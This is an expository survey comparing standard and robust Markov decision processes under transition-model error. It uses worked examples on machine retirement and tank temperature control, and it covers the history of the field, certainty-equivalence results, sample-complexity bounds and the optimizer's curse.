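# Choosing between robust and standard Markov decision processes when the transition model is slightly wrong

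## Standard and robust MDPs, and how each can be wrong

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice. At each step, a decision maker sees the current state of a system, picks an action and collects a reward. The system then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates the first uses to the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers wanted to know how to manage an inventory over time. Researchers in artificial intelligence and software verification have since adopted MDPs too.

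Planners rarely know the transition probabilities, so they work from an estimate that is slightly wrong. They can treat the estimate as exact and solve the standard MDP. They can instead solve a robust MDP, which means choosing a set of models around the estimate and finding the plan that does best if the worst model in the set is the true one. A third option is to put a probability distribution over the candidate models and maximize the average result. Choosing between the standard and robust MDPs is not easy, because usually neither the estimate nor the worst model is the true one.

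### The standard model

An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a starting state and a transition model P. The transition model is a table whose entry P(s' | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. The "Markov" assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

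A policy, written π, is a rule for picking actions. It may depend on everything that has happened so far, and it may involve the toss of a coin. The return of a policy under a given transition model is the expected sum of its discounted rewards:

J(π, P) = E[ r(s0, a0) + gamma r(s1, a1) + gamma² r(s2, a2) + … ]

Here s0 and a0 are the state and action at the first step, s1 and a1 are those at the next, and E is the average over all the random paths that π and P can produce together. The discount factor gamma is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. One can also read 1 − gamma as the chance at each step that the process stops and yields no more rewards. According to Grand-Clément, this was the original meaning in the 1950s. On that reading, a process lasts 1/(1 − gamma) steps on average, or 100 steps when gamma = 0.99. This average is called the effective horizon.

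The standard way to find the best policy runs through the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + gamma × sum over s' of P(s' | s, a) V(s') ]

V(s) is the highest return that any policy can reach from state s. It equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action leads to. Because V appears on both sides of this equation, we solve it iteratively, starting from any guess and repeatedly putting the current guess into the right-hand side to get the next one. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most gamma, so the guesses converge to a unique solution. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives an optimal policy, which depends only on the current state and involves no randomness.

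All this assumes that the planner knows the true P. A planner who has only an estimate, P-hat, can use it instead. The resulting policy is the nominal policy, which some authors call certainty-equivalent.

Take a machine with one decision attached to it. While it works it earns 1 per period, and it keeps working into the next period with probability p. A broken machine earns nothing ever again. As long as the machine still works, its owner can retire it for a single payment of 40. With gamma at 0.99, the Bellman equation for the working state has just two options in it:

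V = max( 40, 1 + 0.99 p V )

An owner who never retires the machine gets V = 1 + 0.99pV, so V = 1/(1 − 0.99p). V is 33.6 at p = 0.98, 50.3 at p = 0.99 and 100 at p = 1.00. The spread is wide because small changes in p cause large changes in the machine's lifetime. It runs for 50 periods on average at 0.98, for 100 at 0.99, and forever at 1.00. Continuing and retiring have equal value when p is about 0.985.

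Suppose the owner has records of 400 working periods for machines of the same make, with four breakdowns. The estimate of p is 396/400, or 0.99. Continuing looks worth 50.3, compared with 40 for the alternative, so the nominal policy is to continue.

### The robust version

A robust planner keeps the states, actions, rewards and discount factor and replaces the single table with an uncertainty set U, the set of transition models that the planner treats as possible. Most often U contains every model within some distance of P-hat, and the largest distance it allows is the radius. The objective becomes

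max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ]

The inner problem finds the model in U that gives a particular policy its lowest return. The outer problem picks the robust policy, which is the one whose lowest return is highest. If the true model lies in U, the robust policy's return is at least this worst-case value. When the radius is zero, U contains only P-hat and the problem is the standard one.

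People in the field like to describe the objective as a game. The planner commits to a policy, and an opponent, "nature", looks at it and picks the most damaging model in U. For an arbitrary set the game can be very hard to solve. Grand-Clément gives a proof that merely finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Most authors therefore assume rectangularity: nature can choose the worst probabilities for each state, or for each state and action, separately from its choices everywhere else. In the state-and-action form, that assumption gives the robust Bellman equation:

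V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + gamma × min over q in U(s, a) of ( sum over s' of q(s') V(s') ) ]

U(s, a) is the set of next-state distributions that U allows after action a in state s, and q is any one of them. V(s) is now the best return the planner can guarantee from s. Only the inner minimum is new, and it is often easy to compute. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey that shares its title with the lecture notes, describe the procedure for a set that puts a lower and an upper limit on every probability. The planner sorts the possible next states from worst to best and gives each its lower limit. It then adds the remaining probability to the worst state until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on until none remains.

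The machine's next state is either working, which is worth V, or broken, which is worth nothing, so the worst distribution puts as much probability on "broken" as U allows. With a radius of 0.01 around the estimate, p can be anywhere from 0.98 to 1.00, so the worst case is p = 0.98 and the equation becomes V = max(40, 1 + 0.9702 V). The solution is V = 40, because running the machine for one more period and then retiring it gives 1 + 0.9702 × 40 = 39.8, which is less than 40. The robust policy therefore retires the machine at once. With p at its estimate, the same calculation gives 1 + 0.9801 × 40 = 40.2, which is more than 40, and repeating it with each new value raises V to 50.3.

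### Origins

Doubts about exact transition probabilities are almost as old as MDPs. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, a thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called it a "very debatable assumption" that the planner knows all the parameters exactly. Silver proposed a Bayesian remedy, in which the planner puts a probability distribution over the unknown probabilities and revises it as transitions are observed. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, considered both a Bayesian treatment and a game-theoretic one, in which the planner maximizes the minimum return. They also worked out the opposite case, in which the transition probabilities are those most favorable to the planner.

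*Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities* (1994) described the unknown probabilities with linear inequalities, which can express either a statistical confidence limit or an expert's verbal judgement of what is likely. Suilen and colleagues trace a parallel line of work in computer science on Markov chains and MDPs with an interval in place of each probability.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, found two gaps in the earlier max-min work. It included no explanation of how to construct the set, and its methods took at least ten times as much computation as a standard MDP. Iyengar's work and that of Nilim and El Ghaoui closed both gaps at nearly the same time. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, built the set from the statistical likelihood of the data and gave an algorithm that takes hardly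 more computation than the standard one. (They minimize costs, so their robust Bellman equation swaps the maximum and the minimum.) Iyengar independently arrived at similar sets and proved the robust Bellman equation under an explicit assumption of rectangularity, an idea from the economists Epstein and Schneider. The journal version, Iyengar (2005), appeared in *Mathematics of Operations Research*.

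### Where model error comes from

Model error is any difference between P and P-hat. Its cause determines whether more data would help and sometimes whether a true P exists. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) lists three assumptions behind an MDP: the decision maker observes the full state, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the transition and reward functions stay the same over time.

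Finite data produces error even when all three hold. The usual estimate of P(s' | s, a) is the number of times the system went from s to s' after action a, divided by the number of times the decision maker took a in s. These estimates scatter around the true probability, most widely for actions that rarely appear in the records. For the machine, with four breakdowns in 400 periods, two standard errors come to almost exactly 0.01, the radius used in the example. The two-standard-error rule is rough at such small counts, but an error of that size is plausible, since a machine with a true p of 0.98 would show four or fewer breakdowns in 400 periods about one time in ten. Four times the data halves this kind of error. It is also the only kind whose likely size the planner can estimate from the data, so Nilim and El Ghaoui, like Iyengar, built their sets from confidence regions.

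The model can also be wrong because the environment has changed since the data were collected. The owner's records may date from before a new supplier took over the bearings, or from a cooler building. Another 4,000 periods of old records would only make the estimate of the wrong number more precise. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* deals with abrupt, large and unexpected changes. Slow drift does the same damage but is harder to notice.

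A model can also be wrong because the modeler has left out states or lumped them together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone controller that receives current user demand but no battery reading, and so cannot make good decisions about charging, however much it learns about demand. Lumping is harder to spot. Suppose half the machines are sound and never break, while the other half have a hidden flaw and a p of 0.98. A model with a single "working" state mixes the two. Among new machines the average p is 0.99, which matches the records. After 50 periods, nearly two thirds of the flawed machines have broken, so most of the survivors are sound and the average p has risen to about 0.995. No single value of p is right at both times, so the one-state model has no true P for the estimate to be close to.

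Finally, the dynamics may depend on the past. If metal fatigue builds up, the chance of a breakdown depends on how long the machine has run since its last service, which the state "working" does not include. A modeler can in principle fix this by adding the running time to the state, so a failure of the Markov assumption can be seen as an omitted state. In practice the fix can require much more data, because each piece of history added to the state multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate and leaves fewer observations for each.

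In *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems*, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider (2001) applied worst-case planning to errors of this sort, including those caused by nearly Markovian processes and by rounding sensor readings. A wide enough uncertainty set can cover such errors, but a confidence interval computed from transition counts measures only sampling variation in the counts, so it can't be used to determine how wide the set must be.

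### What each formulation gets wrong

A planner who solves the standard MDP assumes that P equals P-hat, knowing that it doesn't. Iyengar wrote in 2002 that analysts ordinarily estimated the probabilities from historical data and computed the optimal policy without accounting for statistical error. Mastin and Jaillet model the discrepancy explicitly in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, where they compute the policy from one set of probabilities and the system runs on another.

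As a result, the forecast can be wrong, and so can the decision, which is worse. *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* (2010) describes it as unsurprising that a strategy's actual performance often differs a good deal from what its designer expected. Suppose the machine's true p is 0.988. Continuing then brings 45.7 instead of the 50.3 the owner expected, but that still beats 40, so the owner has chosen correctly. At a true p of 0.98, the forecast and the decision are both wrong. Regret counts only the bad decision, because it is the return lost under the true model compared with the policy that is optimal for that model. In a problem with many states, it is hard to tell in advance which of these problems a given error will cause, since the return depends on the entries of the table in a complicated way. Grand-Clément points out that a policy with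 a good return under P-hat may not have one under other models, even close ones.

The robust planner relies on a weaker assumption, that the true model is in U, but this can also be false. Grand-Clément explains that when U comes from random data, the probability that the robust policy earns at least its worst-case return, or floor, is no lower than the probability that U contains the true model. A valid 95 percent confidence region therefore gives a floor that holds at least 95 percent of the time. However, the region accounts only for the error it measures, not for changes such as a new supplier of bearings. A narrow set also gives little protection. If the owner had chosen a radius of 0.005, U would have limited p to between 0.985 and 0.995. The worst-case return for continuing would have been 40.2, so the robust policy would have kept the machine running. At a true p of 0.98, it would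 have earned 33.6.

The other false element is the opponent. Minimizing over U represents an opponent who sees the planner's policy and responds with the worst model in U, but a machine's breakdown rate does not respond to its owner's plans. Iyengar conceded that such an adversary is "not always appropriate". Under rectangularity it may pick new probabilities every time the system returns to the same state, whereas in many applications the true probabilities are constant but unknown. Iyengar also proved that this difference disappears if the planner uses only stationary policies, which depend on the current state alone. Even then, the max-min objective in the machine problem gives all the weight to p = 0.98 and none to 0.99, the planner's best estimate. The set includes 0.98 and excludes 0.979, though the two fit the records almost equally well. It also includes 1.00, which cannot be right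 for the fleet as a whole because four breakdowns were recorded, but this does no harm here because the worst case is at the other end of the set.

For the owner, with an estimate of 0.99 and a radius of 0.01, the nominal policy continues and the robust policy retires. What each choice costs depends on the true p:

| True p | Return from continuing | Return from retiring | Regret of the nominal policy | Regret of the robust policy |
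|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 33.6 | 40 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 40 | 0 | 10.3 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

If the only problem is finite data, the main risks are in the first two rows. The owner could lose 6.4 by trusting the estimate or 10.3 by guarding against error in it. In the fleet with the hidden flaw, each machine belongs to either the first row or the last, and the estimate of 0.99 is wrong for all of them.

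## The case for planning with the estimated model

If the estimate of 0.99 is exactly right, retiring the machine leaves its owner 10.3 worse off. A planner who trusts the estimate avoids that loss, and can defend the choice by arguing that small errors in a model often do little harm. Control theorists call this approach certainty equivalence. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, point out that guarantees for the method are hard to prove because small modeling errors can build up over a long horizon. Most earlier work on systems with unknown dynamics therefore built in some robustness.

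### Flat optima

Suppose the owner also has to set the machine's speed, and that running it at speed x brings a return of 50 − 2(x − x*)². The best speed, x*, depends on the transition probabilities, so an owner who has only estimated them will miss it by some amount e and lose 2e². An error of 1 reduces the return by 2, an error of 0.1 by 0.02, and an error of 0.01 by 0.0002.

The same thing happens near any smooth maximum. The slope there is zero, so a small step away changes the return by an amount roughly proportional to the curvature times the square of the step. If the best policy also shifts smoothly as the model changes, a model error of size ε produces a policy error proportional to ε and a loss proportional to ε². An owner who plans with the wrong probabilities can lose almost nothing from the decision but still misjudge the return by an amount proportional to ε.

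A cruder argument, which doesn't assume smoothness, gives a weaker bound that is only linear in ε. If switching from the true model to the estimate changes the return of every policy by at most cε, then the nominal policy loses at most 2cε, because the estimated return can be up to cε too high for the chosen policy and up to cε too low for the best one.

The original choice between continuing and retiring is discrete. With the estimate at 0.99, the nominal policy has zero regret for every true p above about 0.985. Below that, regret rises roughly in a straight line, reaching 6.4 at 0.98. When there are only a few separate actions, an error is harmless until it is large enough to overcome the action gap, the difference in long-run value between the best and second-best actions.

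### Linear-quadratic control

The flat-optimum argument has its most complete proof in linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering. The state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and the action u is another list, such as forces. The next state is

x_next = A x + B u + w

where w is random noise and the matrices A and B do the job of the transition table. Each step has a cost that is quadratic in x and u, and the controller tries to minimize the average cost over an endless run. A controller that knows A and B does best with u = Kx, where K is a fixed matrix, the gain. It comes from the Riccati equation, which is the form the Bellman equation takes in this problem.

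Mania and colleagues suppose that the estimates of A and B are each within ε of the truth. They prove that, for small enough ε, the nominal controller's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most Cε², where C depends on the system. Their proof first shows that an error of ε shifts the solution of the Riccati equation by an amount proportional to ε, and that the gain shifts in proportion too. An exact formula then turns the error in the gain into a cost. In one dimension it reads

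excess cost = (long-run variance of x) × (a constant) × (gain used − best gain)²

This is the variance under the controller in use. If that controller barely stabilizes the system, x swings widely and the variance can be very large, so the squared error is a good guide only when the system is comfortably stable.

Mania and colleagues compare this with a robust controller from *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017). Dean and colleagues estimate A and B from experiments, bound the estimation error, and then choose a controller that minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case cost within those error bounds. They prove that the controller's relative excess cost is at most 5z when z is at most 1/5, so under that condition its cost is at most twice the optimum. Here z is the model error multiplied by factors that reflect the size of the best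 gain and how strongly the optimally controlled system amplifies disturbances.

The difference between ε and ε² matters most when data are plentiful. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how the error shrinks using a one-dimensional system with no control input, x_next = a x + w, with a between −1 and 1. After T steps, the error in the estimate of a has a standard deviation of about √((1 − a²)/T). For a = 0.9, that is 0.01 after 1,900 steps and 0.001 after 190,000. A hundred times as much data therefore divides the error by 10, the robust controller's guaranteed loss by 10 and the nominal controller's by 100. These formulas apply only once there is enough data for the estimate to behave predictably, a minimum the survey calls the burn-in time.

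Mania and colleagues state that the error ε must be much smaller to guarantee that the nominal controller stabilizes the system than to guarantee that the robust one does. The constant C in their bound is also much worse, because it includes the fifteenth power of a number that measures the size of the system's matrices, whereas the robust controller's bound includes only the square. If that number is 3, the factors are about 14 million and 9. Mania and colleagues chose a short formula over a tight one, so the true losses may be far smaller, but they too conclude that robustness is important at moderate levels of error. In Dean and colleagues' simulation, controllers designed from the estimate alone frequently left the system unstable, even with abundant data, while the robust method found a stabilizing controller from few observations.

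A small example shows both sides. Let x be the amount by which a tank's temperature differs from its target. Without correction, this deviation is multiplied by a at each step, so x_next = a x + u + w, where u is the correction and w is noise with variance 1. The penalty per step is x² + 1000u², which penalizes corrections heavily. The estimate of a is 1.05. The nominal controller is optimal for a = 1.05. The robust controller guards against every value from 1.00 to 1.10, which in this example makes it optimal for a = 1.10.

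| True a | Lowest possible cost | Cost of the nominal controller | Cost of the robust controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 32 | 61 | 111 |
| 1.05 | 112 | 112 | 145 |
| 1.06 | 132 | 136 | 155 |
| 1.08 | 173 | 238 | 180 |
| 1.10 | 216 | 1,009 | 216 |
| 1.11 | 237 | unlimited | 240 |

When the true a is 1.06, an error of 0.01 in the estimate, the nominal controller's cost is 3 percent above the minimum and the robust controller's is 17 percent above it, which favors trusting the estimate. At 1.10, the nominal controller's cost is more than four times the minimum. At 1.11, its corrections are too weak to stop the deviation from growing, so even an error of 0.06 rules out trusting the estimate.

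The ε and ε² rates are both upper bounds, so the linear one does not prove that the robust controller really loses that much. In the tank example, if the estimate is right, an exact worst-case controller loses 2.4 with a radius of 0.01 and 0.7 with a radius of 0.005. Halving the radius cuts the loss to between a quarter and a third, close to the quarter that a squared law would give. Still, Mania and colleagues report that earlier experiments by Dean's group had shown the nominal controller doing better at small errors. One of the group's own robust designs, which guaranteed only stability, also did well there. Its robustness constraint stopped binding once the error was small enough, so it produced essentially the nominal controller.

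### Hidden states and changing dynamics

When the controller sees only noisy measurements of the state, it usually estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new measurement, and applies the gain to that estimate. Mania and colleagues prove that the excess cost is still proportional to ε² if ε is small enough. How small ε must be depends on the system, and they note a classic result by Doyle that such controllers have no margin of safety guaranteed for all systems.

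Zheng, Furieri and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control for Output Feedback Systems*, designed a robust controller for this setting. Its guaranteed loss is linear in the error, which they acknowledge is worse than the squared rate for certainty equivalence, but the controller is guaranteed to stabilize every system within the error bound. They proved this only for systems that are already stable without control, which would exclude the tank.

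*Certainty Equivalent Quadratic Control for Markov Jump Systems* (Du, Sattar and colleagues, 2021) covers a problem closer to the usual MDP, because part of the model is a table of transition probabilities. A Markov jump system switches at random between several modes, each with its own A and B, and the controller can see which mode is active. If the matrices are off by at most ε and the table of switching probabilities by at most η, and both errors are small enough, the nominal controller's excess cost is at most proportional to (ε + η)². So errors in a probability table can add as little cost as errors in the matrices. However, the actions in this problem are still continuous and do not affect the switching.

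### Whether any other use of the data does better

Lam (2021) proved in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that, for smooth problems with plenty of data, a little caution does not improve on the nominal policy. Empirical optimization means choosing the decision that would be best if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. For a planner who builds P-hat from counts, that is the nominal policy. Lam compares it with methods that have a tuning parameter λ, such as a radius, and that reduce to empirical optimization when λ is zero.

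The speed example contains the main idea. Suppose the owner's estimate of the best speed is off by +0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance, so the loss is 0.5 either way. A cautious owner who shifts the setting by 0.3 misses by 0.8 or 0.2, and loses 1.28 or 0.08. The average loss is now 0.68, and it also varies more. In general the loss is

2(e + λ)² = 2e² + 4eλ + 2λ²

The middle term averages out to zero over the possible errors, leaving extra variability and an extra cost of 2λ².

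Lam extends this to many dimensions and to every rate at which λ might shrink as the number of observations n grows. Estimation error shrinks as 1/√n. If λ shrinks faster than that, the caution soon makes no difference, and if it shrinks more slowly, the λ² term dominates and the decision is worse. If λ also shrinks as 1/√n, as the width of a confidence interval does, the cautious decision has both a higher average loss and more variability. For any penalty that rises with the loss at a constant or increasing rate, empirical optimization has the lowest expected penalty, up to terms that become negligible, so the result also applies to planners who especially dislike large losses. Lam also shows that averaging over a Bayesian posterior gives the same performance as plugging in a good estimate, to this order of accuracy.

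Lam's result holds only to first order. The losses here are of order 1/n, and Lam acknowledges that a very small amount of regularization can reduce the average loss by an amount of order 1/n². The theorem also assumes independent observations, a fixed number of decision variables, and a decision that changes smoothly with the data and with λ. Lam notes that other methods can do better outside these conditions, including with small samples, very many variables, and some objectives that are not smooth.

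Lam also considers an objection based on work by Gotoh, Kim and Lim. They found that a small amount of robustness raises the expected cost in proportion to λ² but reduces the variance of the cost in proportion to λ, which looks like a good trade. Lam replies that a decision maker who cares about this variation should include it in the objective from the start, and that it averages out when the same decision applies to many cases. The averaging argument is more convincing for the owner of a large fleet than for the owner of one machine.

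The theorem can apply to an MDP in which the planner tunes a continuous setting such as speed, because the discounted return is a smooth function of the transition probabilities. With finitely many actions, the decision jumps from one action to another. Letting the owner continue with probability x, between 0 and 1, makes the decision continuous, but the best x is then normally 0 or 1. Lam's version of the theorem for optima on a boundary requires a small λ to shift the decision in proportion. At such an end point a small λ does not shift it at all, and Lam calls this kind of case inconclusive.

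In practice, the two policies tend to perform equally well with enough data, because both choose the better action if there is one. Suppose the owner had records of 1,600 periods instead of 400, with the same rate of breakdowns. Two standard errors would be just under 0.005, and with that radius the robust policy would also continue. Lam's theorem therefore gives the owner no reason to prefer the nominal policy at 400 periods, where the two policies still disagree.

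### Finite MDPs with a simulator

A different line of work deals directly with finitely many states and actions. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, assume that the planner has a simulator of the true system. It returns a random next state for any state and action, and the planner calls it N times for each pair. The planner then sets P-hat to the observed frequencies and solves the standard MDP. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the resulting policy is very likely to be within ε of the optimum from every starting state if N is about

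1 / ((1 − gamma)³ ε²)

leaving out a constant and a logarithmic factor. (Here ε is the loss in return, not the error in the model.) With gamma at 0.99, returns can be as high as 100, and coming within 10 of the best takes on the order of 10,000 samples per pair. Earlier work had established that, for ε up to 1, no method can promise the same accuracy in every MDP with substantially fewer samples. Planning on the empirical model is therefore minimax optimal, meaning that its guarantee for the hardest MDP is as good as any method's, apart from those factors.

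Planning with the estimated model works even if the estimated transition table is poor. In an MDP with a million states, 10,000 samples per row leave at least 99 percent of the row's entries at zero. But the Bellman equation uses each row only to compute the average value of the next state, and 10,000 samples can estimate an average well regardless of the number of states. The proof is difficult because the planner computes the values from the same samples. Agarwal and colleagues get around this by studying, for each state, a modified MDP in which the system never leaves that state. The values in the modified MDP do not depend on the samples drawn from that state, so the usual statistics of averages apply. An earlier proof for the same method needed about as many samples as the table has entries.

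Their result covered losses up to 1/√(1 − gamma), which is 10 in the example, so it needed at least about 1/(1 − gamma)², or 10,000, samples per pair. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, lowered that minimum to about 1/(1 − gamma), or 100, again leaving out logarithmic factors. With substantially fewer samples than that, no method can reliably beat a random guess. Li, Wei and colleagues changed the planning step slightly. They either added a tiny random amount to each reward, or set a random threshold for how close to the best an action must look and took the first action on the list that met it. The random rewards break near-ties, so that one policy is clearly the best in the empirical model, which the proof requires. For problems with a fixed number of steps, plain planning on the estimate was enough.

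These guarantees are weaker than the squared law in that the guaranteed loss ε is only proportional to the sampling error in the model, since both shrink as 1/√N. In the hardest MDPs, one action is better by an amount just too small for N samples to detect, and robust planning can't remove that difficulty. A robust planner might still match the nominal planner's rate, and either could do better in a particular MDP.

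The formula also gives only a weak guarantee when data are scarce. With 400 samples and gamma at 0.99, ε is 50 before constants and logarithms, more than the 40 the owner gets by retiring the machine. The formula assumes that the simulator behaves like the true system and supplies equally many samples for every action. Records of past operation may contain only a handful of observations of some actions, and a nominal planner may then choose one of them because a few lucky outcomes made it look good.

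## The case for planning against the worst plausible model

Suppose a new brand of bearing has run for 20 periods without a breakdown. The estimate of p is 1.00, so a nominal planner values the machine at 100 with the new bearing and 50.3 with the old one, and switches. But a bearing with a true p of 0.86 would also get through 20 periods about one time in twenty, and running the machine on it until it broke would be worth only 6.7. A robust planner can account for how few observations there are. Grand-Clément suggests adjusting the radius for each transition to the number of observations behind it, which gives the new bearing a wider interval than the old one.

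Nilim and El Ghaoui argued for robust planning, saying that optimal policies are often very sensitive to the transition probabilities, so estimation errors limit the use of MDPs on real problems. They also thought the Bayesian alternative was hard to apply because it requires a complete prior distribution over transition tables.

### A floor on the return

Let π_R be the robust policy and P the true model. If P is in U, then

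J(π_R, P) ≥ min over Q in U of J(π_R, Q) = the robust value

The inequality holds because P is one of the models over which the minimum is taken, and the equality is the definition of the robust value. These two facts complete the proof, which holds wherever in U the true model lies.

The inequality also holds for any other policy, so a nominal planner can quote a valid floor too. For example, continuing to run the machine has a floor of 33.6 when p is between 0.98 and 1.00. Nilim and El Ghaoui give a recursion that computes the floor of any given policy.

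If the set is rectangular, the floor holds even when the probabilities change over time. The robust Bellman equation ensures that the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state is at least V(s) under every distribution in the set. The planner can apply this bound at each step, even if the distribution changes between steps. An owner who keeps the machine running because p lies between 0.985 and 0.995 can count on 40.2 even if p drifts with the seasons, as long as it stays in that range.

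Nilim and El Ghaoui also partly answer the objection that no real opponent reacts to the planner's policy. They prove that the robust value is the same whether the planner or nature moves first, so an opponent who sees the policy does no more damage than one who must commit to a model in advance. The robust policy is therefore also optimal for one particular model in the set, which for the machine is p = 0.98.

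If P lies outside U, the proof fails at the first step, and the damage depends on how far outside it is. Suppose that moving a probability of at most d between next states would bring each row of P into the set. The same step-by-step argument then shows that the return falls short of the floor by at most

d × (highest V − lowest V) × gamma / (1 − gamma)

For the owner with a floor of 40.2 and a true p of 0.984, d is 0.001 and the formula limits the shortfall to 4.0. The actual shortfall is 1.5, since continuing yields 38.7. If d were 0.01, the limit would be 39.8, nearly the whole floor.

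### The optimizer's curse

A nominal planner's forecast also tends to be too high, for a reason that Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, explained. Suppose the estimated value of every option is right on average. The option with the highest estimate is then more likely than the others to be one whose value the planner has overestimated, so on average it turns out to be worth less than its estimate. If X_a is the estimated value of option a,

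E[ max over a of X_a ] ≥ max over a of E[ X_a ]

because the highest estimate is never lower than any particular one. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias for decisions that minimize an average cost over the data, and relates it to overfitting in machine learning.

When the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average with three options, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. This bias shrinks as the options' true values move apart, a result that held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the simulated figures in their original paper.

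The effect can be large in the machine problem. Suppose the owner can choose among five brands of bearing, all with a true p of 0.99, and has records of 400 periods for each. A brand breaks down four times in its records on average, but the best-looking of the five does so only 1.9 times. The nominal planner picks that brand and forecasts the return from its estimated p. The robust planner picks it too, but subtracts 0.01 from the estimate and retires the machine for 40 if the result is worth less than that. Averaged over all the records the owner might have had, the results are:

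| Planner | Average forecast | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 70.7 | 50.3 |
| Robust | 42.3 | 47.6 |

With only one brand, the average forecast for running the machine would have been 53.5, so most of the excess comes from choosing among five. The remaining excess over 50.3 arises because overestimating p raises the forecast by more than underestimating it lowers it. The robust forecast is never too high in this example, since even a record with no breakdowns gives a lower limit of 0.99. But the robust planner retires a machine worth keeping whenever the best record shows three or more breakdowns, which happens 26 percent of the time, and so it earns less than the nominal planner despite making better forecasts.

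In other problems the curse also leads to a worse decision. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with two states. Going right from the first state ends the process with a reward of 0. Going left leads to a second state with many actions, each with a reward that averages −0.1 and has a standard deviation of 1. If there are ten such actions and the planner has tried each once, the highest reward it has seen will average 1.44, so it is likely to go left and lose 0.1 on average. The noise here is in the rewards, but noisy transition estimates can have the same effect, since overestimating a state's value makes every action that leads to it look better.

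Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how common the problem is. They collected 55 papers from the past decade of *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and 53 of them measured those gains with an estimated model. They then simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, for which researchers had reported large improvements in employment. In the simulation no assignment could do better than a random one, but the usual methods still produced estimated gains of around 60 percent.

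A common precaution is to choose the policy with one model and evaluate it with another, fitted to separate data. Bastani and colleagues show that this check can fail because both models may share a bias. The same bias would undermine a robust planner whose uncertainty set allowed only for sampling error, because the true model would lie outside the set. But an inflated forecast doesn't prove that the policy is bad. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the original refugee-matching teams showed gains using a method that doesn't rely on a predictive model.

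Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The planner starts from a prior distribution over the true values, updates it with the estimates, and picks the option with the highest updated average. This removes the curse if the prior is right. According to *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), the difficulty is knowing where to get the probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui's complaint is similar.

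The robust floor also avoids the curse, because if P is in U, the floor holds for all policies at once, including whichever one the planner picks after looking at the data. But U must cover the errors in every row together. Five independent 95 percent intervals, one for each brand, all contain the truth only about 77 percent of the time, so each interval must be wider than it would be for a single brand.

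### What the robust forecast guarantees and the nominal one does not

In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) compares the two forecasts mathematically. In the paper's setting, states and actions can be continuous, and the next state is a known function of the current state, the action and a random disturbance, such as a day's demand in an inventory problem. The disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and the planner has N past draws. Ramani calls the nominal planner's problem an empirical MDP and centers the robust planner's set on the observed frequencies.

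Ramani proves that if the radius shrinks to zero as N grows, both the robust value and the actual return of the robust policy converge to the best possible return. For a finite N, the radius can be large enough for the set to contain the true distribution with any desired probability, such as 95 percent. Under further conditions on how smoothly costs and next states vary, the following then holds with at least that probability, from every starting state at once:

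best possible return − B ≤ robust value ≤ actual return ≤ best possible return

(Ramani works with costs, so the inequalities in the original are reversed.) The planner thus gets both a valid floor and a limit on regret. B shrinks with the radius, so with enough data the planner can make B as small as desired while keeping the floor valid.

The amount of data required can be very large. B includes a factor of 1/(1 − gamma)², which is 10,000 when gamma is 0.99. Ramani calculates the sample size for the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If the disturbance consists of three numbers, halving B takes eight times as many samples, and the multiple is larger with more numbers. Under Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for the nominal policy, halving the loss takes only four times as many samples, although they study a different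 problem, with finitely many states.

Ramani uses a counterexample to show that the empirical MDP lacks the first of these guarantees. The planner chooses one of two actions, and a fair coin determines the cost. The first action costs 12 on tails and 2 on heads, or 7 on average. The second costs 8 on tails and 4 on heads, or 6 on average. The planner doesn't know that the coin is fair, so it estimates the probability of heads from the observed share. Whenever that share is above one half, the planner underestimates the expected cost of the action it chooses. The forecast is therefore at least as high as the true expected cost with probability 0.75 after two tosses, 0.5 after any odd number, and between 0.5 and 0.75 after any larger even number. The empirical forecast doesn't provide an upper bound with more than 75 percent confidence at any sample size.

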